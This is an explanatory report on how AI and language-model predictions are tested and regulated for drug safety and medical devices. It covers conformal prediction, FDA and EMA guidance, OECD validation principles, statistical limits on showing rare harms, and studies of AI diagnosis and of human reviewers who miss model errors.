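Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to produce a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The tester chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, for example 90% of the time.

Suppose a model predicts how toxic compounds are on a scale from 0 to 100, and a laboratory has measured the toxicity of 99 compounds that the model has not seen. The tester calculates the model's error on each compound and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 12 points, the tester extends each new prediction by 12 points in both directions, so a prediction of 40 becomes a range from 28 to 52.

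The 90% guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If the new compound is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99. The chance that it is in one of the first 90 places is 90/100, and in all those cases the range contains the true value. With *n* past cases and a target hit rate of *t*, the tester uses the error in place

*k* = (*n* + 1)*t*, rounded up.

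The tester needs at least 99 past cases for a 99% hit rate. With fewer, *k* is larger than *n*, and only a set containing every possible answer meets the target.

The argument holds even if the model is inaccurate or its confidence is meaningless. However, the ranges for a poor model will be wide and may have no practical use.

The same method works for yes-or-no questions. The error is then 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If the 90th smallest error is 0.7, the set includes every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 30%. A compound that the model gives an 85% probability of being harmful gets the set "harmful", while one given 60% gets both "harmful" and "harmless". The laboratory could accept the prediction for the first compound and test the second.

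But the guarantee applies to all the sets together, not to the single answers that users would act on. A set with both answers can't be wrong, so if half the compounds get both, the single answers for the other half could be wrong 20% of the time and the overall hit rate would still be 90%. The hit rate can also be well below 90% for a rare type of compound if it is higher for common ones. Testers can calculate a separate limit for each type, but each type needs enough past cases.

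The new cases must also resemble the old ones. Suppose 60 of the 99 past errors were below 6 points, and the laboratory moves to a new chemical family where the model's errors are typically twice as large. The 12-point range would then contain the true value only about 60% of the time, and the model's output would not show the change. Scientists are often most interested in compounds unlike those already tested, which is one reason chemical regulators ask for the range of compounds on which a model is valid.

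Leakage also invalidates the guarantee. If the model had memorized the answers for some of the 99 compounds, its past errors would be too small and the ranges for new compounds too narrow. A laboratory can guard against both problems by measuring a random sample of the new compounds and using the results to update the limit. It cannot do this for answers that cannot be observed, such as the lifetime harm from a very low exposure, because it has no measured errors to start from.

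## What evidence do regulators ask for?

Regulators ask a company to show that a model is reliable enough for the particular decision it supports. For drugs, the FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) gives the most detailed description of the evidence needed. From 2016 until the draft's publication, the FDA handled more than 500 drug submissions with AI components.

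### The FDA's draft guidance on drugs

The FDA's draft covers AI that produces information or data to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It applies to laboratory and animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and monitoring after approval. One of the FDA's examples is using AI to reduce the number of animal toxicity studies.

The draft excludes drug discovery. It also excludes office tasks, such as writing a submission, if they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. Whether a model is in scope therefore depends on how it is used. Using a model to choose which compounds to pursue is drug discovery, but the guidance applies if the company later gives the FDA one of the model's predictions as a reason for not running a liver study.

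The company has to establish the model's credibility, which the FDA defines as trust, based on evidence, in the model's performance for a particular context of use. The context of use is the model's role and scope in answering a specific question. Evidence gathered for one context of use does not automatically count for another.

The guidance was still a draft well into 2026. The FDA's web page for the guidance, in a March 2026 copy, labels it "Draft Level 1 Guidance" and "Not for implementation". A July copy of the US health department's page for it and a late-August alert from the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), also list it as a draft.

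A final version would not bind companies either. In FDA guidance, "should" means the agency recommends something, and a company may take another approach if it satisfies the law. But it still has to convince the FDA that its drug is safe and effective, so it would need a good alternative to the recommended evidence.

### Model risk

The amount of evidence depends on model risk, the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. The FDA assesses this risk by combining model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the decision compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be, taking into account how likely the harm is. The company judges the consequence from the question alone, ignoring how it plans to use the model.

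The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. In the second, a model uses images to check that each vial contains the right volume of an injectable drug, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch. The table adds two possible uses of a model in liver testing.

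| Use of the model | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending trial participants home (FDA) | High | High | High |
| Checking the volume in vials (FDA) | Low | High | Medium |
| Exempting compounds from a further liver study | High | High | High |
| Only adding liver studies that toxicologists had not planned | Low | High | Medium |

The consequence is the same in both liver cases because a wrong decision could expose people to a drug that damages the liver. The model's influence differs because the model in the last row can't remove any existing protection.

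The FDA adapted these ideas from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. Many of the 100 or more organisations and people who commented on the draft wanted more clarity and concrete examples, according to Citeline's *Guidance Feedback Highlights Outstanding Questions In AI Development*. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy asked which kinds of risk the FDA meant. The draft's examples concern harm to patients, but other parts seem to imply a broader meaning.

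### The seven steps for a liver-testing model

The FDA's examples stop after the third of seven steps, because the later steps depend on the details of each drug programme. A made-up case can show how those steps might work. Suppose a company wants to test several new compounds in people. All of them have been through the standard laboratory and animal tests, and the company wants to use a language model to help decide which need a further liver study.

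Step 1 is to define the question of interest. Here it is "Which compounds need a further liver study before people take them?"

Step 2 is to define the context of use. The model receives each compound's structure and standard test results, and gives a probability that the compound will harm the liver. The company proposes to skip the further study for any compound with a probability below 10%. It must also state whether other evidence will affect that decision, and in this case none will. A description such as "the model helps identify toxic compounds" would be too vague, because it leaves out what happens to the compounds that the model ranks as safe.

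Step 3 is to assess the model risk, which is high, as in the third row of the table.

Step 4, writing a plan for establishing credibility, involves the most work. For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for a full description of the model's inputs, outputs, architecture, parameters, development data and training process. If the company starts from a pre-trained model, as nearly all users of language models do, the plan should specify the pre-training dataset and how the company obtained the model.

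The plan also has to describe the test. The FDA asks for test data that are independent of the data used to develop the model, for example from a different clinical trial or different batches of a product. The company should explain how it kept the two datasets separate and justify any overlap. With a conventional model, it can keep them separate by setting aside some compounds before training, but a language model's training data may already include published results for those compounds. The safest choice for a language model is therefore a sealed-answer test on compounds whose results the company has never published.

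The FDA also asks for:

- an explanation of how well the test data represent the cases on which the company will use the model;
- a comparison of predictions with observed results, with confidence intervals for every performance estimate;
- an account of how the company estimated the uncertainty of the predictions;
- a test of the person and the model together, if a person will review the output.

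The draft sets no pass mark, although the FDA expects stricter criteria for riskier models. Suppose the company has unpublished liver results for 300 compounds, 60 of them harmful. It decides in advance to pass the model only if the 95% interval for the share of harmful compounds the model catches lies entirely above 90%. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk assessment and the plan with the agency before going further, and the pass mark is an obvious topic for that meeting.

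In step 5, the company carries out the plan. It runs a fixed version of the model, which catches 57 of the 60 harmful compounds (95%). The interval runs from about 86% to 98%, so the model fails. To pass with the same catch rate, it would have needed a test set with about 140 harmful compounds.

Step 6 is to write up the results and any departures from the plan. If the company discovered after the test that a patent had disclosed the results for five of the compounds, it should report this and ideally give the results without those five compounds.

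Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. The FDA lists five options if it is not.

| The FDA's option | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Reduce the model's influence | Add a test on human liver cells, and skip the further study only if both results are favourable |
| Make the assessment more rigorous or add development data | Measure more compounds, for a larger test or for further training |
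| Add controls that reduce the risk | Test the blood of trial participants more often for signs of liver damage |
| Change the modelling approach | Replace the language model with one built to predict liver toxicity |
| Reject or revise the context of use | Let the model add liver studies but never remove them |

For most drug decisions, the FDA assesses a model's output at a fixed point in time. If the company kept using the model for new compounds, it would need a plan to monitor the model's performance and retest it after changes. The draft discusses such plans mainly for manufacturing, where a model may run for years.

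### When no similar compound has a known result

The seven steps include no separate procedure for a compound unlike any with a measured result. The company has to explain how far its test data apply to such a compound, and they may hardly apply.

Indirect evidence can still come from testing the model on whole chemical families for which it has received no worked examples, again using unpublished results. If the model catches 95% of harmful compounds in familiar families and 70% in unfamiliar ones, 70% is the better estimate for a new type of compound. Even that could be too high, because the new compound may differ more from the familiar families than the test families did.

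This kind of evidence might justify using the model to raise concerns about the compound, but hardly to dismiss them. To skip the liver study, the company would need other evidence about the compound itself, such as tests on liver cells. That evidence would lower the model's influence on the decision, which is the first option in step 7.

### The OECD principles and the valid domain

Chemical regulators have dealt with unfamiliar compounds for longer. In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for validating models that predict a chemical's effects from its structure. According to these principles, a model should have:

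1. a defined endpoint, meaning the specific effect that it predicts;
2. an unambiguous algorithm;
3. a defined domain of applicability;
4. appropriate measures of how well it fits its training data, how stable it is and how well it predicts new cases;
5. an explanation in terms of a biological or chemical mechanism, if possible.

The domain of applicability is the range of chemicals for which a model gives reliable predictions. Suppose a developer built a model from carbon-based compounds with molecular weights between 150 and 500. A compound that contains a metal or has a weight of 700 is outside the domain, and a regulator has little reason to trust the prediction. In practice, definitions usually also consider how similar the compound's structure is to those in the training data. Predictions inside the domain can still be wrong, since a small change in structure can make a harmless compound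 toxic.

A language model has no obvious domain, because it will answer for any compound and its users can't inspect its training data. The company in the example could define a domain from its own test results, accepting a prediction only if the test included at least, say, ten similar compounds and the model did well on them. It would test any other compound in the laboratory. For the algorithm to be unambiguous, the company would at least have to fix the model version, the prompt and the settings, and show that repeated runs give the same answer.

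The OECD principles are advice, but EU law contains similar conditions. Under Annex XI of REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, a company can use a prediction from a structure-based model in place of a test if four conditions hold. The model must be scientifically valid, the substance must be within the model's domain, the result must be adequate for classifying the substance or assessing its risk, and the company must document the method adequately. A prediction for a substance outside the domain does not qualify, even if the model's confidence is high.

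Drug regulators already accept predictions from computer models for one narrow purpose, which is assessing whether impurities in drugs might cause mutations in DNA. Under an international guideline, ICH M7, a company normally doesn't need to test an impurity in the laboratory if two kinds of model, one based on expert rules and one on statistics, both predict no mutations. This works partly because the models predict the result of a single standard test on bacteria, and chemists have results from that test for thousands of compounds. Liver damage in patients has many causes, and there are far fewer reliable data on it, so the precedent gives only limited support to the liver-testing model.

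### European rules on medicines

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, set out its position on AI in a reflection paper adopted in September 2024. Like the FDA, it asks for more evidence when the risk is higher, and it holds the company responsible for showing that a model and its data are fit for their purpose. It generally considers AI in drug discovery low-risk, but if the results become part of the evidence that regulators review, it expects the company to follow the principles for nonclinical development.

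The EMA is also more explicit about leakage. It recommends separating test data from training data early, but warns that this does not remove the risk of unintended leakage. For high-risk uses, it therefore wants companies to test a model prospectively on newly acquired data. In the liver example, these data could come from studies that are still running. In January 2026, the EMA and the FDA issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development, including a clear context of use and performance tests that reflect the risk.

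The most restrictive European text is the draft of Annex 22, a proposed addition on AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, which the European Commission opened for consultation in July 2025. The draft permits only static, deterministic models for critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A static model does not change while in use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models for critical tasks, but may use them for other tasks if qualified staff take responsibility for checking the output.

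The draft requires the models it permits to be tested on independent data and to perform at least as well as the process they replace. It also suggests that a model with low confidence in a result should mark it "undecided", a form of selective answering. The July 2025 text could still change after the consultation. If the Commission adopts the annex, it will become part of the guide inspectors use to enforce EU manufacturing law.

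The draft's ban is a simple way to avoid unpredictable output, but it applies to every language model. A manufacturer could not use one for a critical task even if the model had passed a large sealed-answer test.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA is considering an approach that would allow generative AI in medical devices if there is enough evidence. It discusses this approach in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026. The agency calls it a discussion paper, not guidance or a proposed change in policy, and the paper leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it discusses.

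The FDA suggests assessing risk on two axes, much as in the drug guidance. One is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. The other is how independently the device acts, which has four levels, as listed by Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*:

- giving information without directing anyone to act;
- directing a person to act;
- acting under a health professional's supervision;
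- acting autonomously.

Some of the FDA's examples appear in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies develop such devices. A device that recommends hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low-risk. One that advises a person with chest pain on whether to go to hospital is high-risk, although it only gives advice. A device that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than one that autonomously orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not move it to a lower level. The FDA also counts sending people to hospital unnecessarily as an error.

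### Testing devices like clinicians

Medical software is usually tested on a representative sample of its possible inputs. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA's concern that for generative AI the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". Medical schools have the same problem, since no exam can include every patient a doctor will see. The FDA is therefore considering tests of competence, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify.

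The tests would have ten elements in four groups.

| Group | What testers would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the intended role, expressing uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculating doses, communicating clearly |
| Generalisability | Giving consistent answers to repeated or reworded questions, working equally well for different groups of patients |
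| Agentic competence, for devices that carry out multi-step tasks | Planning safely, noticing errors in tools, getting human approval before irreversible actions |

Testers would examine the finished device, including its prompts, search tools and safeguards. The language model's benchmark scores would not be enough. Companies would set the scoring rules and pass marks before testing. Graders, including any language models used for grading, would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. This would prevent a conflict of interest, but a grading model could still make the same errors as the model it grades, since Kohli found shared errors among models from different developers.

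The FDA recognises that public benchmarks may be in a model's training data. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA asks whether qualified third parties could hold sequestered datasets, which would make sealed-answer tests available to many companies. Testing could then continue in the clinic, using anything from past patient records to prospective studies, depending on the risk.

One open question is how good a device has to be. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's suggestion of comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". These standards could be very different. Where most clinicians do badly, as the specialists did at predicting experiments in SciPredict, a device could match the median and still be unreliable. The FDA also asks whether to compare a device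 with the care patients would otherwise receive, since they may face a long wait for a specialist or get no care at all.

### Confidential files and monitoring after release

Most companies that make these devices use another developer's language model and know little about how it was built. The FDA suggests that the developer could voluntarily send the agency a confidential file, called a Foundation Model Device Master File. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their own applications without seeing its contents.

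Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists what a file might contain, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results by patient group and commitments about updates. Information about training data could help the FDA judge whether a device maker's test was independent. A file would not mean that the model was approved, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. The FDA acknowledges that developers may see little reason to take part.

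The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before its release if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. The company could repeat the original tests periodically and after every change to the underlying model, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly supports this exchange. It argues that a study before release can bankrupt a small company and measures one version of a device on one group of patients, whereas monitoring also finds failures that nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar flexibility on paper for other devices but has been reluctant to grant it. Monitoring is better at finding some errors than others. Clinicians reviewing conversations could quickly spot a wrong dose, but if a device wrongly reassures people with a slow-growing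 cancer, the harm may not be visible for years.

### Responses to the discussion paper

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the autumn, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports using the two axes to guide risk management and decide how much evidence a device needs. It opposes using them to create a new legal classification, and it worries that companies will design products around the boundaries between levels. It wants objective criteria and worked examples because the line between giving information and directing action is unclear. It also objects to treating a device as riskier just because patients use it. It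 argues that a tool that collects information for a future appointment is very different from one that recommends an immediate change in medication.

The Chamber also dislikes testing "competency", because it thinks this implies that a device has general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, since the FDA's ten elements include that task and the agency would choose which elements to test based on the device's intended use. But a list of tasks can't cover everything a patient might type into a chatbot, so the device would still need to be tested on how it handles unexpected questions.

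Covington points out that the FDA does not specify how much evidence each level of risk requires. Lenz argues that the agency should first have explained how companies should set pass marks for devices with such varied output.

### What is binding

Almost all of these documents are advice or drafts. The table shows their status and whether each would apply to the liver-testing model.

| Document | Status | Application to the liver example |
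|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI for drugs | Draft advice | Yes, if the prediction supports a decision about safety |
| OECD principles | Advice | Yes, as a general standard for predicting chemical hazards |
| REACH, Annex XI | Binding EU law | No, unless the compound also has uses outside medicine |
| ICH M7 | Advice | No, it covers impurities that may cause mutations |
| EMA reflection paper | Advice | Yes, if the results support an application in the EU |
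| Annex 22 | Draft, as of July 2025 | No, it covers manufacturing |
| FDA discussion paper | Neither guidance nor policy | No, it covers medical devices |

Companies must by law show that their drugs are safe and effective, whether or not they use AI. If an agency finds the evidence for a model unconvincing, it can reject it and ask the company for the liver study without a special rule about language models.

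## Where do these tests fall short in regulated use?

A company can follow every step of the FDA's draft guidance and still lack the evidence it needs. Some harms are so rare that an affordable test probably won't include a case. Some outcomes occur only after the company has replaced the model, and others never occur because the decision prevents them. Even the authorities disagree about the answers to some questions.

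### Rare harms and the rule of three

Suppose a company wants to show that its medical chatbot misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. It tests the chatbot on *n* independent emergencies, and the chatbot recognises them all. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result like this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the company can rule out every rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The limit is the rate for which

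(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, a test on 300 emergencies with no misses limits the miss rate to about 1 in 100. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 emergencies with no misses, and most sealed-answer tests are far smaller than that.

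The 3,000 cases are enough only if the chatbot misses none of them. After a single miss, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the company would need about 4,700 cases to support the same claim. A chatbot that misses only 1 in 10,000 emergencies, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of missing at least one in 3,000.

The cases must also be independent. If the company writes ten versions of each of 300 patient stories, it has 3,000 conversations, but a chatbot that misunderstands a story may fail on all ten versions. The test then supports a limit on the failure rate closer to 1 in 100.

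Emergencies are a small share of what people ask a chatbot. If they make up 1% of conversations, a random sample would need about 300,000 conversations to contain 3,000 of them. Testers can instead collect emergencies from medical records or ask doctors to write them. This is much cheaper, but an emergency a doctor writes for a test may be easier to recognise than a real one.

The company could also have a nurse review the conversations as a safeguard. If the nurse catches nine in ten of the chatbot's misses, the chatbot's own miss rate only has to be below 1 in 100, which takes about 300 test emergencies without a miss to show. But the company then has to show that the nurse catches nine in ten, using emergencies that the chatbot missed. A chatbot that misses 1 in 100 would miss only about 30 in 3,000 emergencies.

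Regulators already accept a similar limit for drugs. For a new drug meant for long-term use in a condition that is not life-threatening, the international guideline ICH E1 suggests that about 1,500 people should usually have taken it before approval. By the rule of three, a harm that none of the 1,500 suffered could still affect 1 in 500 patients. Agencies approve such drugs and watch for rare harms afterwards. They could treat a model the same way, except that a drug's formula usually stays the same for decades.

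### What carries over to a new version

A model that forecasts five-year survival after a breast cancer treatment will probably be replaced several times before the five years are up. Users sometimes don't learn of a change, as when Google replaced the Gemini model behind the same name during Fezzi's audit. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a device can also change when its safeguards or data sources do.

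Replacing a model matters less when its forecast supports a single decision, because the company can still score the forecast when the outcome arrives, even if the model no longer exists. It is a bigger problem when the company wants to use an old version's track record to justify trusting a new one.

The test questions, the scoring rules and the experts' scores on those questions still apply to a new version of the model. So does evidence about unchanged parts of the system, such as the document library it searches. The old version's error rate and calibration do not automatically apply, because the new version can be better on average but worse at a particular task.

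The company can estimate how much worse the new version might be without knowing the correct answers. If two versions give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, they are both right or both wrong, so their error rates can differ by no more than the share of cases on which they disagree. Suppose the old version had an error rate of 5%, and the two versions disagree on 20 of 1,000 new cases (2%). The new version's error rate on those 1,000 cases is at most 2 percentage points higher than the old one's. If the old version's error rate is still 5%, the new version's is at most 7%.

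This comparison takes little time or money, but a 2-point margin is too wide to show that a harm stays below 1 in 1,000. Experts can still examine the 20 cases where the versions disagree instead of all 1,000, since only in those can one version be right and the other wrong. The comparison also works only if the old version's 5% error rate holds for the new cases and the old version is still available to run.

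A company can keep the model available by using a fixed, dated version and getting the developer to agree to run it until the new version has passed its tests. However, patients may then go without the new version's improvements for months.

Since 2022, US law has also let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

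Such a plan is hard to write for a device built on someone else's language model, because the device maker does not know what the model's developer will change. The device maker could describe the change as "replace the model with a later version" and set out the tests that any replacement must pass. But the FDA expects planned changes to be specific, so it might not accept such a general description.

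Repeated testing also makes it easier to pass by luck. If a company tries ten inadequate versions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. The plan should limit the number of attempts or require new questions for each one.

### Decisions that hide the outcome

When a company drops a compound because a model predicts it is harmful, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. The same is true when an agency refuses a drug. The missing results can make a model look better or worse than it is.

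In the invented example below, a company uses a model to assess 1,000 compounds. It drops those the model predicts are harmful and runs a full liver study on the others.

| Model's prediction | Compounds | Actually harmful | Actually harmless | Does the company find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 260 | 120 | 140 | No |
| Harmless | 740 | 80 | 660 | Yes |

The company sees that 660 of 740 predictions were right, an accuracy of 89%. Over all 1,000 compounds, the model was right on only 780, or 78%. Because of the model's errors, the company also lost 140 harmless compounds, any of which could have become a useful drug, and no record of that loss exists.

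More studies of the same kind would not reveal the problem. The company's results are consistent with all 260 dropped compounds being harmful or all being harmless, so the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 92%.

The best remedy is to study a random sample of the dropped compounds in the laboratory. If the company tested 50 of the 260 and found 23 harmful, it would estimate the model's overall accuracy at about 78%, with an interval of roughly 75% to 82%. That requires 50 studies, which are hard to justify to a manager who believes the model. This approach also doesn't work for harms that appear only in patients, because it would be unethical to give people a compound that seems dangerous just to check a prediction.

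The company could also run the model silently at first, as a hospital can. Some outcomes would still be missing because the company drops compounds for other reasons, but the model would not have caused those gaps.

Testers have less evidence about refused drugs. If a drug that one agency refuses is sold elsewhere, its record there provides some evidence, although the patients and the way doctors use it may differ. In 2025, the FDA began publishing many of the letters in which it declines to approve a drug. Testers can use them to check whether a model predicted the agency's objections, but not whether the drug would have harmed anyone.

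### When the authorities disagree

In April 2023, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) lowered its tolerable daily intake for bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in some plastics and can linings, to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. The tolerable daily intake is the amount a person could take in every day for life without appreciable risk. The new figure was 20,000 times lower than EFSA's previous one. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reviewed the evidence and proposed 200 nanograms, 1,000 times higher than EFSA's. The European Medicines Agency also disagreed with EFSA.

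Much of the dispute was about which effect to count as harm. EFSA based its figure on an increase in a type of immune cell in mice. The German institute did not think the evidence linked that increase to disease, and based its own figure on effects on sperm in animals. A 60-kilogram person who takes in 1,200 nanograms a day would be at 100 times EFSA's limit and a tenth of the German one.

If a tester used either figure as the answer key, a model could fail for agreeing with a competent authority. But several related questions do have answers that a tester can score:

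- What did EFSA conclude in April 2023, and on what grounds?
- At what doses did the mouse study find more immune cells?
- If a risk assessor follows EFSA's published method and accepts that effect as harmful, what intake results?
- Which authorities disagree, and about what?

The last question is especially important for users, because a model that gives 0.2 nanograms without mentioning the dispute would mislead an official in Berlin, even though its answer matches an official figure.

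Testers could also ask a model to forecast what an authority will decide. The European Commission adopted a ban on BPA in materials that touch food in December 2024, so testers could now score a forecast made in 2023. But the ban did not settle the disagreement over which effect in animals matters for people, which is partly about how cautious to be when the evidence is unclear. A company using a model on such a question should have it set out the evidence and the options, and leave the choice to the authority.

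### From simulated cases to patients

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

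*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains the method. The system or doctor starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the whole case answers each request. If the published case has no result for a test, that model invents a plausible one. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

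The researchers checked these helper models fairly carefully. Doctors reviewed 508 of the replies to requests and found none that gave away the diagnosis. The doctors also agreed well with the grading model, with kappas of 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for diagnoses made by doctors.

Published cases might be in the training data, so the researchers kept the 56 newest for a final test. Most had appeared after the models' cutoffs, and the system did about as well on them as on the older cases. Recall probably doesn't explain the 2025 results. But newer models may have read more of the cases. The benchmark's page, *SDBench* by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, combines the published results for the validation and test cases, so a tester would need to repeat the comparison with each new model.

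The most serious gap is that none of the journal's patients were healthy or had a harmless condition. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease that isn't there. Suppose 10 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a rare, serious disease. A system that recognises 83% of such cases would find about eight of them. Suppose it also wrongly diagnosed a serious disease in 5% of the other 990, a made-up rate because the journal cases can't provide a real one. It would then frighten about 50 people, and about six out of seven of its alarms would be false.

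The simulation is also tidier than a clinic, where patients forget things and tests are sometimes wrong. In Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Microsoft's Dominic King criticises multiple-choice tests because "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Requiring MAI-DxO to request information is a real improvement, but the answers come in clinical language, and the invented test results always fit the rest of the case.

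The doctors were also at a disadvantage in the 2025 version because they were all generalists, who in practice might refer such patients to a specialist. The 2026 study did not include teams of specialists either, so it can't show whether the system would outperform a hospital.

Another study, published in Science in April 2026, came closer to practice. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) reports that researchers from Harvard and Boston's Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI model on actual past cases, including some from the hospital's emergency department. They gave it the information available at three stages, from the patient's arrival to admission. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that 67% of the model's diagnoses were correct or nearly correct, compared with 55% of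 the doctors'.

That 12-point lead is much smaller than the 47-point lead on the journal cases. The two studies used different models, cases and standards, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of simulation, but it does suggest that nobody should expect so large a lead in an ordinary hospital. The emergency cases also came from records in which staff had already written down what they noticed, and the model's answers didn't affect anyone's care.

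Microsoft next plans to test MAI-DxO on patients at Beth Israel, with no start date so far. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. The comparison could show how often the system raises false alarms, but not whether its advice makes patients better off.

### Secrets on both sides

A company testing another developer's model usually can't inspect the training data, and the developer usually can't see the company's sealed questions. The FDA's proposal for confidential developer files would help with the training data, if developers choose to take part.

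Sealed questions are at risk as soon as a company sends them to the developer's computers. Suppose a drug company has unpublished liver results for 300 compounds. To test a model, it has to send the compounds' structures, which may be its most valuable secrets. If the developer keeps the structures and trains on them, the next version of the model may learn them. If the company also sends the results, for example to ask the model to explain its mistakes, the next version may learn the answers too.

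Contracts can forbid both storage and training, but a court can override a promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. OpenAI said the order did not cover business customers with zero-data-retention agreements, so a company with sensitive data would have been much safer with one of these than with an ordinary account.

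The safest course is to run an open-weight model on the company's own computers, if one is good enough. Otherwise, the company can divide its compounds at random into three batches of 100 and use a new batch for each version. It can then also check for leaks by comparing a new version's results on used and fresh batches. If the version gets 90% right on a used batch and 75% on a fresh one, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The drawback is that even if a version makes no errors on 100 compounds, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

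### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Companies and agencies often respond to these problems by having a person check the model's output. Recent studies suggest that reviewers miss many errors.

In a 2025 simulation in npj Digital Medicine, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors AI-written drafts of replies to patients. The researchers had planted errors in four of the 18 drafts. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

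In a randomised trial in Pakistan the same year, Qazi and colleagues had 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, diagnose six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers introduced errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the wrong suggestions lowered scores on those cases by about 23 points.

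Both studies were small and used written cases, and a doctor responsible for a real patient might be more careful. But reviewers could also do worse in practice. Between a fifth and a half of the items in these studies contained errors, and people generally find very rare mistakes harder to spot.

A reviewer who catches one error in three is a weak safeguard. If a model makes a dangerous error in 2% of 1,000 reports, the reviewer will miss about 13 of the 20 errors. The error rate after review would be below 1 in 1,000 only if the model's own rate were below 1.5 in 1,000. To show that, the company would still need to test the model alone on about 2,000 cases without finding a dangerous error, compared with 3,000 if there were no reviewer.

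Reviewers who form their own view before seeing the model's may not be more accurate than those who see the model's first. Everett and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who saw it after giving their own scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%. However, the study measured overall accuracy, which can improve even when reviewers accept many of the model's mistakes.

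Reviewers may also lose skills that they stop using. A 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of them before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The AI was an image-recognition system, not a language model, and other changes over the same period may have contributed to the drop. But a similar effect among reviewers would weaken any plan that relies on people to catch a model's errors.

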